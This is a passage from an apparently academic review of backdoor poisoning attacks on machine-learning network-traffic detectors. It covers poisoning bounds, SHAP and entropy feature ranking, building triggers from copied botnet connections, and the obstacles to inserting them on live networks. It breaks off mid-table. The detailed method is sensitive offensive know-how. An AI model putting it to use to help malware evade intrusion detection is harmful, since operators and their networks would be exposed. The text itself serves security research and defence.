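Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked when a backdoor is possible at all. Their answer rests on *memorization capacity*. This is the number of separate sets of inputs, all outside the clean data, that a type of model can label in any way whatever while still labelling the clean data correctly. If the capacity is zero for the triggers an attacker can use, no backdoor meets their definition of success. If it is at least one, a backdoor exists, and the number of poisoned points that suffices is of the order of

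$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\text{VC} + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and VC (the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) measures how flexible the type of model is. The size of the clean training set does not appear in the formula. As the clean data grow, the poisoned share can shrink towards zero.

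The formula is not useful as an estimate, though. A linear classifier with 1,152 features has a VC dimension of 1,153. If we ignore the unknown constant factor, the formula gives about 11,600 poisoned points for a 90% success rate and 95% confidence. That is far more than the successful attacks on CTU-13 used, if the counts above are roughly right.

An attacker may also be unable to use spare capacity in feature space. Every connection has one protocol and one connection state, so the protocol counts and the state counts in a data point add up to the same total. A linear model could contain a backdoor that affects only points where the totals differ, but no real traffic produces such points.

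Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, give the result closest to the density argument. They prove that an attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, the direction and size of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. For a trigger of a given size, the best direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger can work.

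A stronger trigger can also make up for fewer points. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate that an attacker who uses a hundredth as many poisoned points needs a trigger ten times as strong against a linear model, but only about three times as strong against a simple model that learns its own features. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single point can be enough. For linear classifiers, their guarantee requires the point to lie further out as the training set grows, possibly thousands of times further than any clean point, although much smaller distances worked on real datasets. They did not study whether a defender would notice such a point. Decision trees should be less exposed to this attack, because a threshold test treats a huge value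 like any other value above the threshold.

All of these results except the single-point proof assume that the attacker adds the trigger to points of the other class and relabels them. In traffic, that would mean putting triggered malware into the training set with a benign label. The model would then train on the same kind of point it later has to classify, and the other features would no longer be a problem. A clean-label attacker can't relabel points, so the theoretical counts probably understate how many the attack needs. Manoj and Blum treat clean-label attacks as a separate line of work. They also assume that each class makes up at least 2% of the data, while malicious points are only 0.7% of the most likely CTU-13 training set.

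*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) shows that, in the clean-label case, a model that fits the poisoned training set well will also do well on clean data, given enough training data. This helps explain why an operator's usual accuracy test misses the backdoor, but the theorem doesn't give the smallest number of poisoned points needed to plant one.

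## Choosing the trigger's features with explanation tools

The same number of poisoned points can have a strong effect in one part of feature space and almost none in another, so the attacker has to decide which features the trigger will set. The main study uses eight of 33 features, which allows about 13.9 million combinations, and testing a single one means poisoning a training set and fitting a model to it. Severi and colleagues avoid this search with tools normally used to explain a classifier's predictions. Each tool gives every feature an importance score, and the attacker takes the top eight.

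They tried three scores. SHAP values come from probing a model's predictions, while information gain and Gini impurity come from training a decision tree.

### Dividing one prediction among its features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on Shapley values from game theory. Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output for one data point.

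Take a model with two features, A and B. Its output is 0.1 when it knows neither, 0.5 when it knows only A, 0.3 when it knows only B, and 0.9 when it knows both. What A adds depends on whether B is already there:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.3** |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.8, which is exactly the distance from 0.1 to 0.9. With $n$ features there are $n!$ possible orders, and the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average of what it adds over all of them:

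$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{r} \Big( v(B_r \cup \{i\}) - v(B_r) \Big).$$

Here $r$ ranges over the orders, $B_r$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in order $r$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output given only the features in a set $S$. The order of the features within $B_r$ does not affect the output, so an exact calculation needs one output for each subset of the features.

Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive division with three properties. The values sum to the model's output minus its baseline, a missing feature gets a value of zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

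Computing $v(S)$ is awkward because a traffic classifier needs all 33 numbers, including the hidden ones. SHAP usually fills the hidden features with values from other data points and averages the outputs. This can combine one machine's protocol counts with another machine's connection-state counts, although the two sets of counts must have the same total in real traffic. The SHAP values therefore depend partly on how the classifier treats traffic that cannot exist.

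Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function on ring-shaped data whose output clearly depends on a feature, even though that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. Shuffling each column of the data before computing the values fixes the problem. They designed the function to produce this result, so it isn't evidence of how often SHAP values miss a feature this way in ordinary classifiers. Missing a feature is also a bigger problem for someone who wants to discard unimportant features than for an attacker, who can overlook a good feature if eight others work.

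### Adding up the values, with or without their signs

A SHAP value describes one feature in one data point, but the attacker needs a single score per feature. In the 2020 malware paper, Severi and colleagues define two ways to get one. *LargeSHAP* adds up the values with their signs and *LargeAbsSHAP* adds up their absolute values:

$$\text{LargeSHAP}_i = \sum_{x} \phi_i(x), \qquad \text{LargeAbsSHAP}_i = \sum_{x} |\phi_i(x)|.$$

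Positive values push a prediction towards malicious and negative values push it towards benign. With four invented data points, the two sums can rank the same features very differently:

| Feature | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | LargeSHAP | LargeAbsSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum packets sent | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sum of bytes received | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.45 | +0.15 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
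| Count of UDP connections | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| Minimum duration | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

LargeAbsSHAP ranks bytes received first because that feature moves the predictions most. LargeSHAP gives it the same score as minimum duration, which hardly affects them. However, LargeSHAP does show the direction of a feature's effect. In this sample, the packet maximum mostly counts as evidence of malicious traffic and the UDP count as evidence of benign traffic.

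The signed sum also depends heavily on which points go into it. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee derive the SHAP value $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. If the attacker computes the average $\mathbb{E}[x_i]$ from the same points it sums over, the positive and negative differences cancel and every feature gets a LargeSHAP score of zero. Summing over malicious points alone avoids this. The choice of points still matters for boosted trees and neural networks, although their signed sums need not cancel completely because these models are not linear.

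The malware attack uses both sums. Its most effective version against boosted trees picks features with LargeAbsSHAP, while a less conspicuous version uses LargeSHAP to find features that contribute strongly to the benign class. The traffic attack also takes direction into account, but it picks the features that contribute most to the malicious class. *TooBadRL* (2025), an attack on agents trained by reinforcement learning, ranks the parts of an agent's input by their average absolute SHAP value, which gives the same order as LargeAbsSHAP.

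### Information gain and Gini impurity

A decision tree produces a ranking as a by-product of its training. At each step the training procedure looks for the feature and threshold that best separate the classes, and for this it needs a measure of how mixed a group of points is. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, part of the documentation for the software used in the main study, defines two such measures. If $p_k$ is the share of the group that belongs to class $k$, they are

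$$H_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k, \qquad H_{\text{Gini}} = \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k),$$

with the logarithm here in base 2, so that the unit of entropy is the bit. Both are zero when all points belong to one class. With two equally common classes, entropy is 1 bit and Gini impurity is 0.5. A split that sends $n_L$ of $n$ points to the left and $n_R$ to the right reduces the impurity by

$$\Delta H = H(\text{all}) - \frac{n_L}{n} H(\text{left}) - \frac{n_R}{n} H(\text{right}).$$

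When $H$ is entropy, this reduction is the *information gain*.

Suppose five benign and five malicious points reach the top of a tree, and a threshold on the maximum number of packets sent separates off four of the malicious ones:

| Group | Benign | Malicious | Entropy (bits) | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten points | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Above the threshold | 0 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
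| Below the threshold | 5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

The information gain is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.65 = 0.61$ bits, and the Gini reduction is $0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.28 = 0.33$.

A feature's importance is the total reduction from all the splits that use it. NeuroData's documentation for a similar tree program gives the usual weighting, which multiplies each reduction by the share of all training points that reach the split. If a threshold on duration now separates the last malicious point from the five benign ones, six of the ten points reach that split, so duration scores $0.6 \times 0.65 = 0.39$ bits. Every group is then pure, so the tree stops growing. The packet maximum scores 0.61 bits, and the other 31 features score zero.

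Some of those 31 may be just as informative. If the *sum* of packets separated the same four malicious points, the tree would still need only one of the two features. The program picks at random between equally good splits, and the unused feature would be assigned no importance.

Severi and colleagues saw this concentration in their rankings. Only one to three features typically had strongly positive scores under entropy and Gini, while SHAP scores were spread more evenly. Because the attack's trigger uses eight features, a tree-based ranking would usually take five or more of them from the low-scoring part of the list, where the order may be close to arbitrary.

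scikit-learn also warns that a small change in the data can produce a completely different tree, and that trees become biased when one class dominates. It recommends balancing the classes before training. The attacker's sample comes from the third Neris capture, where about 4% of the data points are malicious by the counts in the 2019 paper on classifier design. Another sample from the same network might therefore give a noticeably different top eight.

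### What each ranking costs the attacker

An exact SHAP calculation for 33 features involves $2^{33}$, or about 8.6 billion, subsets, so in practice people estimate the values from a sample of subsets. Kernel SHAP, the version for models that the user can only query, fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs. According to the SHAP documentation, it evaluates the model 2,048 times plus twice the number of features by default for each prediction it explains.

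For 33 features, that makes 2,114 evaluations per data point, or about 2.1 million for a ranking based on 1,000 points. With the 1,152 features that the 2024 paper on defences gives for CTU-13, the same ranking would take about 4.4 million. These totals assume a single reference point fills in the hidden features. With 100 background points, each evaluation takes 100 queries, so the totals grow a hundredfold. An attacker can accept rougher estimates (*TooBadRL* uses between 100 and 10,000 samples per explained state), but even 100 queries for each of 1,000 points is 100,000 queries.

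A detector that only watches a live network has no interface for such queries. The attacker would have to turn each one into real traffic, which is impossible for many of the mixed data points that SHAP creates, and would also need to see the classifier's output. Even then, at one query per 30-second window, explaining a single data point with 2,114 queries would take more than 17 hours.

Fitting a decision tree to the attacker's own sample requires no queries to the victim's model. Severi and colleagues use the tree only to rank features, so it does not have to copy that model closely.

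The difference in effort depends more on whose model the attacker examines than on the method. An attacker could also train a substitute classifier on the sample and compute SHAP values for it. In the malware paper, Severi and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by designing a 16-feature trigger with SHAP values from a neural network and using it against boosted trees. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the boosted trees' accuracy on triggered malware fell by about 82%. In a separate test, they trained the substitute on only 20% of the training data, and accuracy on triggered malware changed by about 4% compared with using all of it. So at least for malware files, the attacker could get a useful feature ranking without seeing the victim's model or most of its data.

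Severi and colleagues also tried Kernel SHAP on malware files, restricted to 17 features that an attacker can change without breaking the file. At 1% poisoning, the victim's model still recognised 44.6% of triggered malware on average. They describe this attacker as slightly weaker than one with a SHAP method built for the victim's type of model, and say that Kernel SHAP took significant computing time.

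### The comparison on CTU-13

Severi and colleagues compared four ways of choosing eight features: entropy, Gini, SHAP and a uniformly random draw. They built a trigger from each choice and used it against boosted trees and a neural network at several poisoning rates. They chose eight features as a compromise between a small trigger and an effective one. They also tried four and sixteen, and found eight was enough for a satisfactory success rate.

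Against the boosted trees, the attack success rate reached 0.7 with 0.1% of the training points poisoned. At 1%, the entropy ranking reached 0.95.

The entropy ranking was the most successful on average against both classifiers. SHAP worked well in some cases but did no better on average than the tree-based rankings, even though only SHAP had access to the victim's model. On the botnet traffic of CIC IDS 2018 and the application traffic of ISCX 2016, SHAP and entropy performed about equally well.

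One possible reason direct access to the model does not help more is that SHAP explains the classifier before the attack, whereas the trigger has to work on a classifier that the operator trains later, on different data. A feature that separates the classes well in the attacker's sample will probably be useful to that later classifier too, whether or not the current one relies on it. The rankings may also share so many features that the remaining differences matter little, or the experiment may be too noisy to show which ranking is better.

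On clean traffic, the poisoned models' F1 fell by less than 0.037 on average across poisoning rates and ranking methods. The loss was slightly larger for the neural network, especially under the entropy and Gini rankings. Severi and colleagues call the side effects minimal, but a loss of 0.037 would matter to some operators. It would lower the boosted trees' F1 from 0.959 to 0.922. If precision stayed the same, they would miss about 142 of 1,000 malicious points, up from 75. An operator who compared the new model closely with the previous one might notice the drop, but would have no particular reason to blame poisoning.

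### Variance and lucky draws

Success rates varied a lot from run to run. Severi and colleagues describe the distribution as somewhat bimodal, with results tending to fall into a higher and a lower group and fewer in between.

An average of five such runs can mislead. Suppose an attack succeeds on 95% of test points in three runs and on 30% in the other two. The average is 69%, which is not close to the result of any run. The standard error of that average is about 16 percentage points, so if another method of ranking features averaged 10 points higher over its own five runs, that would not show it was better. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the order of entropy, Gini and SHAP should be treated with caution. An average of 0.7 could also mislead an attacker, who gets one attempt at poisoning a particular training set and may get a result like those of the two low runs.

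Trigger size explains part of the variation, as triggers with more connections tended to have higher success rates. This makes the rankings harder to compare, because the chosen features determine which malicious traffic the attacker copies, and so how many connections the trigger contains. A ranking could produce higher success rates partly because it selects features with high values in busy traffic. Comparing the methods at equal trigger sizes would help separate the effect of feature choice from that of trigger size. Severi and colleagues leave a closer analysis of the variation to future work.

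The random draw gave inconsistent results, doing worse overall than the three rankings but occasionally picking useful features. If only three features matter, a random draw of eight out of 33 includes at least one of them 58% of the time. With 1,152 features, the chance falls to about 2%.

Occasional success for the random baseline would be less surprising, even with 1,152 features, because the trigger is not limited to the eight that the attacker selects. Whichever features are drawn, the attacker then copies whole connections from a malicious data point. An attacker who copies a connection for its unusual duration also copies its packets, bytes and connection state, any of which may matter to the classifier. The random baseline therefore still benefits from every later step of the attack.

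### Do important features make better triggers?

Research on backdoors in other kinds of tabular data is mixed on whether a trigger should use important features. *CatBack* (2025) describes an earlier attack that deliberately used the six least important ones. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023). They averaged the importance scores from five kinds of classifier, then planted a trigger in one numerical feature at a time. They used one synthetic dataset and others covering forest types, particle physics, loans and astronomy.

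At a poisoning rate of 3%, even the worst feature gave a success rate close to 100% in all but one case. The choice of feature mattered only at very low rates, where one feature could need a poisoning rate at least twenty times as high as another for the attack to succeed. A feature's importance clearly predicted success on the particle-physics data and on the synthetic data, where all features had similar distributions, but not on the other datasets. On the loan data, two of the three neural networks often learned the trigger better when it was in a less important feature.

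Features whose values were bunched tightly together also made better triggers than features with evenly spread values. This fits the density argument. Pleiter and colleagues used trigger values just beyond the range of the data, where a tightly bunched feature may have few ordinary points nearby to counteract the poison.

In most of their experiments, the attacker can change labels, which probably makes a feature's importance less relevant. An unimportant feature may even work better with changed labels, because the model has not already learned to associate its values with another class. For a clean-label attacker, features the model already relies on seem a better choice, although the tabular experiments do not test this directly.

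The CTU-13 results suggest that the explanation tools play a modest role. Ranking the features works better than choosing them blindly, and it probably helps most at the low poisoning rates that make the attack practical. But a single decision tree is good enough for the ranking, and the attacker doesn't need a detailed explanation of the victim's model.

The ranking also doesn't determine what values the features should take, which can matter just as much. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* always used the features with the largest summed absolute SHAP values, yet average attack success on one malware dataset ranged from about 6% to 78% depending only on the values. For traffic, another useful baseline would skip the ranking and copy connections from a randomly chosen malicious data point. If that worked nearly as well as the entropy ranking, most of the attack's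 success would come from the copied traffic rather than the choice of features.

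## Turning chosen feature values into real connections

After ranking the features and choosing eight, the attacker still has to turn them into connections. This step hardly exists for images. Gu and colleagues could paste a sticker onto a photo of a stop sign because the classifier reads the pixels directly, and changing one pixel doesn't affect the others. A traffic classifier reads 33 sums, extremes and counts. The attacker can change these only by making connections, and every connection changes many of them at once.

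### The gap between numbers and traffic

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Let $\varphi$ be the procedure that turns traffic $z$ into a feature vector $x$. The attacker wants $x + \delta$, looks for traffic $z'$ that produces it, and usually ends up with

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta.$$

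The extra term $\eta$ stands for *side-effect features*, the unplanned feature changes that come with building a real object. In an Android app, a new function call needs parameters and supporting code, which have features of their own. In traffic, adding a connection to raise the largest packet count also raises the number of connections and probably the byte sum.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real objects exists whenever some change in the feature values fools the classifier and the attacker can produce any permitted change exactly. Pixels meet the condition about exact changes, but connections don't. The proof concerns evasion, and the paper's own attack is on Android malware. Severi and colleagues adopted its constraints for poisoning, where they amount to roughly this:

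| Constraint | For poisoned traffic |
|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can add connections but can't delete or edit existing ones |
| Preserved semantics | The malware and the user's own programs have to keep working |
| Plausibility | The new connections have to look real to an analyst |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The pattern has to survive whatever the operator does to the log before training |

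Adding connections preserves the semantics almost automatically because the existing connections don't change. The effect of preprocessing is harder to predict. For example, an operator who drops failed connections before training would remove part of any trigger that contains them.

Traffic features also depend heavily on one another. *XION* (2026) describes models that predict traffic features from related ones. On benign traffic from CIC IDS 2018, the median $R^2$ (the share of a feature's variation that the prediction accounts for) was 0.99. Some of these relationships are trivial because some features are computed from others, but the strong relationships also linked different properties, such as packet lengths and the timing between packets.

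Attacks that ignore these dependencies can look much stronger than they are. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven standard evasion attacks on a network dataset and found that up to 80.3% of the altered points broke the rules of the domain, for example by belonging partly to two protocols. Discarding the invalid points cut the severity of most attacks by 52% to nearly 100%. The remaining severity may still be overstated, because the published filter checks protocols, services and flags but not whether the bytes would fit into the packets.

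The same problem affects some backdoor research. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* plants backdoors by changing one or two features directly in the dataset. One is the number of packets per second in a flow. This rate is the packet count divided by the duration, so a row in which only the rate has changed describes a flow that can't exist. A defender could find it by recomputing the rate. The attack still makes sense for someone who publishes a poisoned dataset, but malware on an office computer couldn't carry it out.

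### Target values that added traffic can reach

Severi and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by copying real malicious traffic. They decide roughly which feature values they want, then look for traffic that already has them.

For each of the eight selected features, the assignment phase sets a target value equal to that feature's 95th percentile among the malicious points in the attacker's sample. Severi and colleagues call this choice a heuristic and justify it on the grounds that the attacker can only add connections.

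The reason is simple arithmetic. Let $b$ be a feature's value in the benign data point and $t$ its value in the trigger's connections alone. After the attacker adds the trigger, the new values are

$$\text{sum or count: } b + t, \qquad \text{maximum: } \max(b, t), \qquad \text{minimum: } \min(b, t).$$

Packets, bytes, durations and counts are never negative, so a sum or a count can't fall below $b$. A maximum can't either, because the connection with the old maximum is still in the log. (A count of distinct external machines may rise by less than $t$, since the trigger may contact a machine that the computer was already communicating with.) The evasion attack *FENCE* updates minima and maxima by the same rule.

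High targets are therefore the safe choice for sums, counts and maxima, since a quiet machine will usually still be below them.

The heuristic picks a high percentile, which is unsuitable for the five features that are minima, because adding connections can lower a minimum but cannot raise it. Suppose the 95th percentile of the shortest duration is 2 seconds. If the user's browser has already made a connection lasting 0.3 seconds, the attacker cannot bring the minimum up to 2 seconds by adding more connections.

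### A prototype from real traffic

Each target is calculated separately, so the full set of targets may describe traffic that never occurred. Suppose some malicious points in a sample come from sending spam and others from scanning for machines that don't answer. The 95th percentiles might be 20 TCP connections, 18 connections in state S0 (no reply) and 15 in state SF (normal). If all the traffic is TCP, these values can't occur together, because the two states add up to 33 connections, which is more than the total of 20.

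The prototype phase searches the malicious points for the one closest to the target values. This point, the *prototype*, is real data, so its values can certainly occur together.

To keep the example small, suppose the attacker selected six features instead of eight. The other targets are 240 packets sent in total, 60 packets sent in the largest connection and a shortest duration of 2 seconds. Two malicious points are in the running:

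| Feature | Target | Spam point | Scanning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP connections | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| State S0 | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| State SF | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| Sum of packets sent | 240 | 230 | 75 |
| Maximum packets sent | 60 | 55 | 12 |
| Minimum duration (s) | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Dividing each gap by its target value gives a straight-line distance of 1.23 for the spam point and 1.56 for the scanning point, so the spam point becomes the prototype. The choice depends on this scaling, because in raw units a feature measured in thousands of bytes would outweigh a count of connections.

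The prototype has only 4 of the 18 unanswered connections the attacker wanted. The number of unanswered connections may have ranked near the top, but it hardly matters in the finished trigger. Using real traffic therefore weakens the link between a feature's importance score and its role in the attack.

An attacker who works only in feature space could stop at either of these phases. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* compares quantile-based, prototype-based and other trigger values for malware files.

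### The connections behind the prototype

The prototype is still a list of numbers. The attacker next goes back to the connection log used to compute it and finds consecutive rows that reproduce its values. These rows are the *Full trigger*.

In the example, the infected machine made 19 TCP connections to port 80 in the window. Between them, the log also contains four name lookups on port 53, so the run is 23 rows long. (The Reduced trigger trims such rows, and the Generated trigger replaces part of the copied material with sampled values.)

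The run should stay together, even though the 19 rows alone would give the same sums, because connections often depend on earlier ones. Another page of the Zeek manual, on *ftp.log*, describes a file transfer that needed two connections. A computer logged in to a server on port 21, and the server directed it to port 31746 to collect the file. About 2.3 seconds after the first connection began, the computer opened the second and received the 74-byte file. Copying only the second row would produce a download that no one had requested. The two connections would also end up in different data points because they use different ports.

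A contiguous run of connections preserves their order and surroundings, but the attacker can't replay it, because the log doesn't contain what the machines sent and a file server will probably use a different port next time. The attacker has to produce new traffic that Zeek would summarise in the same way.

### Insertion

The last phase takes the run of connections and some benign-labelled data points and produces the poisoned points from which the classifier learns the backdoor.

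Here is what happens when the trigger lands on the quiet office computer from the first worked example and on a second computer whose user is browsing heavily:

| Feature | Trigger | Quiet, before | Quiet, after | Busy, before | Busy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP connections | 19 | 4 | 23 | 40 | 59 |
| State S0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| State SF | 15 | 3 | 18 | 40 | 55 |
| Sum of packets sent | 230 | 27 | 257 | 900 | 1,130 |
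| Maximum packets sent | 55 | 10 | 55 | 80 | 80 |
| Minimum duration (s) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The quiet computer's values end up fairly close to the prototype's. On the busy one, the maximum and minimum don't change, and the sum of packets is almost five times the prototype's. The four lookups on port 53 go into a separate data point on each machine, although they may also raise the count of distinct ports in the data point for port 80.

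Sums change again when the attacker uses the backdoor, because they now include the malware's own traffic. If the malware sends 400 packets to port 80 in the same window, the sum becomes 630, a value that neither poisoned point had. The maximum stays at 55 as long as none of the malware's connections is larger. Maxima should therefore make steadier triggers than sums on quiet machines, and testing triggers built only from maxima would show whether the steadiness helps.

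Side-effect features cause less trouble in a backdoor attack than in evasion. An evasion attack targets a classifier that is already trained, and Pierazzi and colleagues note that side effects may push its score in either direction. In a backdoor attack, much the same side effects appear in the poisoned training points and in the later malicious traffic, so the classifier can learn them as part of the trigger.

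### Recorded logs and live networks

Severi and colleagues tested the trigger on recorded datasets, not on a live network. Because they worked with the rows of existing connection logs rather than only editing the 33 feature values, the dependencies between sums, counts and maxima hold. In a log, the trigger is complete and falls in the window the researchers chose, but an attacker who has to send it over a network can't be sure that all of it will arrive or that it will fall in the intended window.

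The 30-second windows are the most obvious difficulty. If the trigger's connections begin over a span of $L$ seconds and the attacker starts at a random moment, the chance that a window boundary splits the trigger is $L/30$, or 40% for a span of 12 seconds. The prototype summarises a whole window, so the span could easily be 25 seconds, which raises the chance to 83%. A split trigger produces two data points, each with only part of the sums, and only one of them includes the largest connection. Knowing the window's length doesn't help the attacker much without also knowing when it starts.

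Long connections can outlast the time window they are counted in. Zeek timestamps each log row with the time of the connection's first packet, so if the operator groups rows by that timestamp, a seven-minute connection is counted entirely in the half-minute in which it began. In an example from *FENCE*, 12 added connections of 432 seconds each were enough to make a malicious data point look benign. A classifier that scores each window as soon as it closes would not yet have those connections' final durations and byte counts.

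Whether Zeek records packets as one connection also depends on the time between them. *Definition of a connection in conn.log*, an old exchange among users, gives the default inactivity timeouts as five minutes for TCP and one minute for UDP and ICMP. Two bursts of UDP packets between the same machines and ports therefore become one row if they are 40 seconds apart, and two rows if they are 70 seconds apart.

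These limits can produce strange logs. In *long SSH connection in conn.log*, a user named Sven found a single remote login recorded as five connections. The first row had the state S1, the next three had OTH, which marks traffic that Zeek picked up midway, and the last had SF. An attacker whose prototype included the three OTH rows couldn't recreate them by opening three new connections, because Zeek would record each one from its beginning and give it a different code.

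The attacker also needs the machine at the other end of the connection to respond in a particular way. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) divides traffic features by who controls them. An attacker can directly set many properties of the traffic it sends and can influence some aggregates by repeating that traffic, but it cannot control features that the remote machine or the network determines. Six of the 33 features in the main study describe packets and bytes received, and most connection states depend on both sides. For example, a refused connection requires the remote machine to reject the attempt.

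*FENCE* avoids this by assuming, for simplicity, that the remote machine sends nothing back. Each of its example connections carries 87 content packets, all in one direction. An ordinary TCP connection can't transfer content until the other side has answered, so the numbers in this example add up, but it would be odd as real traffic. Copied connections are more realistic in this respect because a real machine once answered them. To get the same answers again, the attacker would need to control the server or use one that responds very predictably.

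The effect of background traffic is harder to judge, because the recorded datasets already include it. The poisoned points in the experiments had real traffic underneath them and the attack still often worked, so it clearly tolerates some drift in the sums. The attacker's software can also measure how busy its own machine is, though it can't predict what the user will do in the next 30 seconds. Drift alone may weaken the attack without stopping it, but it would occur alongside split windows and changed replies, and the recorded tests don't measure that combination. Sending the trigger through a closed laboratory network with Zeek running would show how many data points end up near the intended values.

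## Attacks on packets, learned features and other classifiers

Nearly every success rate so far comes from one bot on one campus network, and from hand-designed statistics. An operator elsewhere will have different traffic and may well use different features. Severi and colleagues repeated their attack on two more datasets and one set of learned features. Other researchers have planted backdoors in classifiers that read individual packets, in the classifiers that eavesdroppers use, and in a detector that its operator keeps updating.

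### The same recipe on other traffic

On CIC IDS 2018 and ISCX 2016, Severi and colleagues kept the statistical features and used only the Full trigger. They reported the success rates in charts and described the trends as similar to those on CTU-13, with significant success at very low poisoning rates.

The ISCX 2016 result is more surprising because it involves no malware. Its trigger is a run of connections copied from video traffic, so the method needs only two classes with different connection statistics and nothing specific to botnets.

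The measurements are rough, though. With 80 test points, a true success rate of 0.7 has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points in a single run. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker poisons only one point in the chat-or-video task, so the result depends on which one. The loss of F1 on clean data ranged from 0.002 to 0.046 and was slightly larger when SHAP chose the features.

### Features that a network learns

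Many recent traffic classifiers don't use hand-made statistics at all. They use an *auto-encoder*, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder $e$ compresses an input into a short code, and the decoder $d$ rebuilds the input from that code. Training usually minimises the average squared error

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - d(e(x_i)) \rVert^2,$$

which involves no labels. Severi and colleagues trained an auto-encoder on CTU-13, kept the encoder, and trained their usual feed-forward network on its codes.

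An auto-encoder needs inputs of a fixed shape, so each data point became a block of 100 consecutive connections instead of a 30-second window. The trigger became a fixed 50 connections, after smaller ones gave poor results. With features chosen by entropy, the attack did much worse than before:

| Poisoning rate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.166 | 0.362 | 0.406 | 0.634 |
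| Standard deviation, five runs | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.109 |
| Loss of F1 on clean data | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.007 |

On the statistical features, the same kind of network reached about 0.7 with the Full trigger. Poisoning 1% achieved almost nothing, and even 10% fell short of 0.7. At 10%, the attacker also has to produce a lot of traffic. If the two training captures hold two-thirds of the roughly nine million connections, they make about 60,000 blocks, and poisoning 6,000 of them takes 300,000 connections.

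Severi and colleagues expected the unsupervised training to weaken the attack, and an invented example shows how it could. Suppose the code has room for one more pattern. Leaving out an ordinary pattern adds an error of 1 to 40% of the blocks, or 0.40 on average. Leaving out the trigger adds an error of 5 to 1% of the blocks, or 0.05 on average, so training keeps the ordinary pattern. If a block has the same code with and without the trigger, no classifier that takes the code as input can respond to the trigger. At 10% poisoning, leaving out the trigger adds an average error of 0.50, so training keeps the trigger instead.

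This can't be the whole explanation, because botnet traffic is rare too, and the code has to preserve enough of it for the classifier to detect the bot. The trigger consists of copied botnet connections, so some trace of it should also survive. Perhaps the compression removes what made the trigger unusual. With the statistical features, the attacker aims for values near the top of the malicious range, where there are few malicious points to counteract the poison. If the encoder maps extreme and ordinary botnet traffic to similar codes, the poisoned points land among many more malicious ones, and the attacker needs more poison to outweigh them.

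The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed the features, the unit of data and the trigger size at once. The blocks alone could affect the results on a live network, because a run of 50 connections that starts at a random place fits inside a single block of 100 only 51% of the time. A fairer comparison would attack sums and counts computed over the same blocks.

### Bursts of packets from one device

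The main study's attacker starts by ranking features. The attacker in *PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) skips that step and inserts short, regular bursts of packets into a device's benign traffic, relying on them to shift whatever statistics the detector computes. The labels stay correct, and the malicious examples in the training set come from sources the attacker can't alter.

The targeted detector works on packets and computes 115 features for each one, mostly running averages and spreads of packet size and timing for the traffic between particular machines. Suppose a device has sent five packets of 60, 60, 1,400, 60 and 1,400 bytes. Their mean size is 596 bytes and their standard deviation is about 656. Adding three 100-byte packets lowers the mean to 410 and the standard deviation to about 572. If the same burst later accompanies an attack, it shifts the attack's statistics in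 a similar direction. The attacker doesn't have to know which of the 115 features the model relies on.

Chathoth and Lee tested this on traffic from a small industrial system with an electric motor standing in for a pump, and on traffic from nine household and office devices. Unless they say otherwise, only one device carries the poison. The table gives the success rate with 2% of the training data poisoned, next to their baseline, in which an attacker changes labels and uses no trigger:

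| Attack to be hidden | Success rate, 2% poisoned | Labels changed to reach a success rate of 1 |
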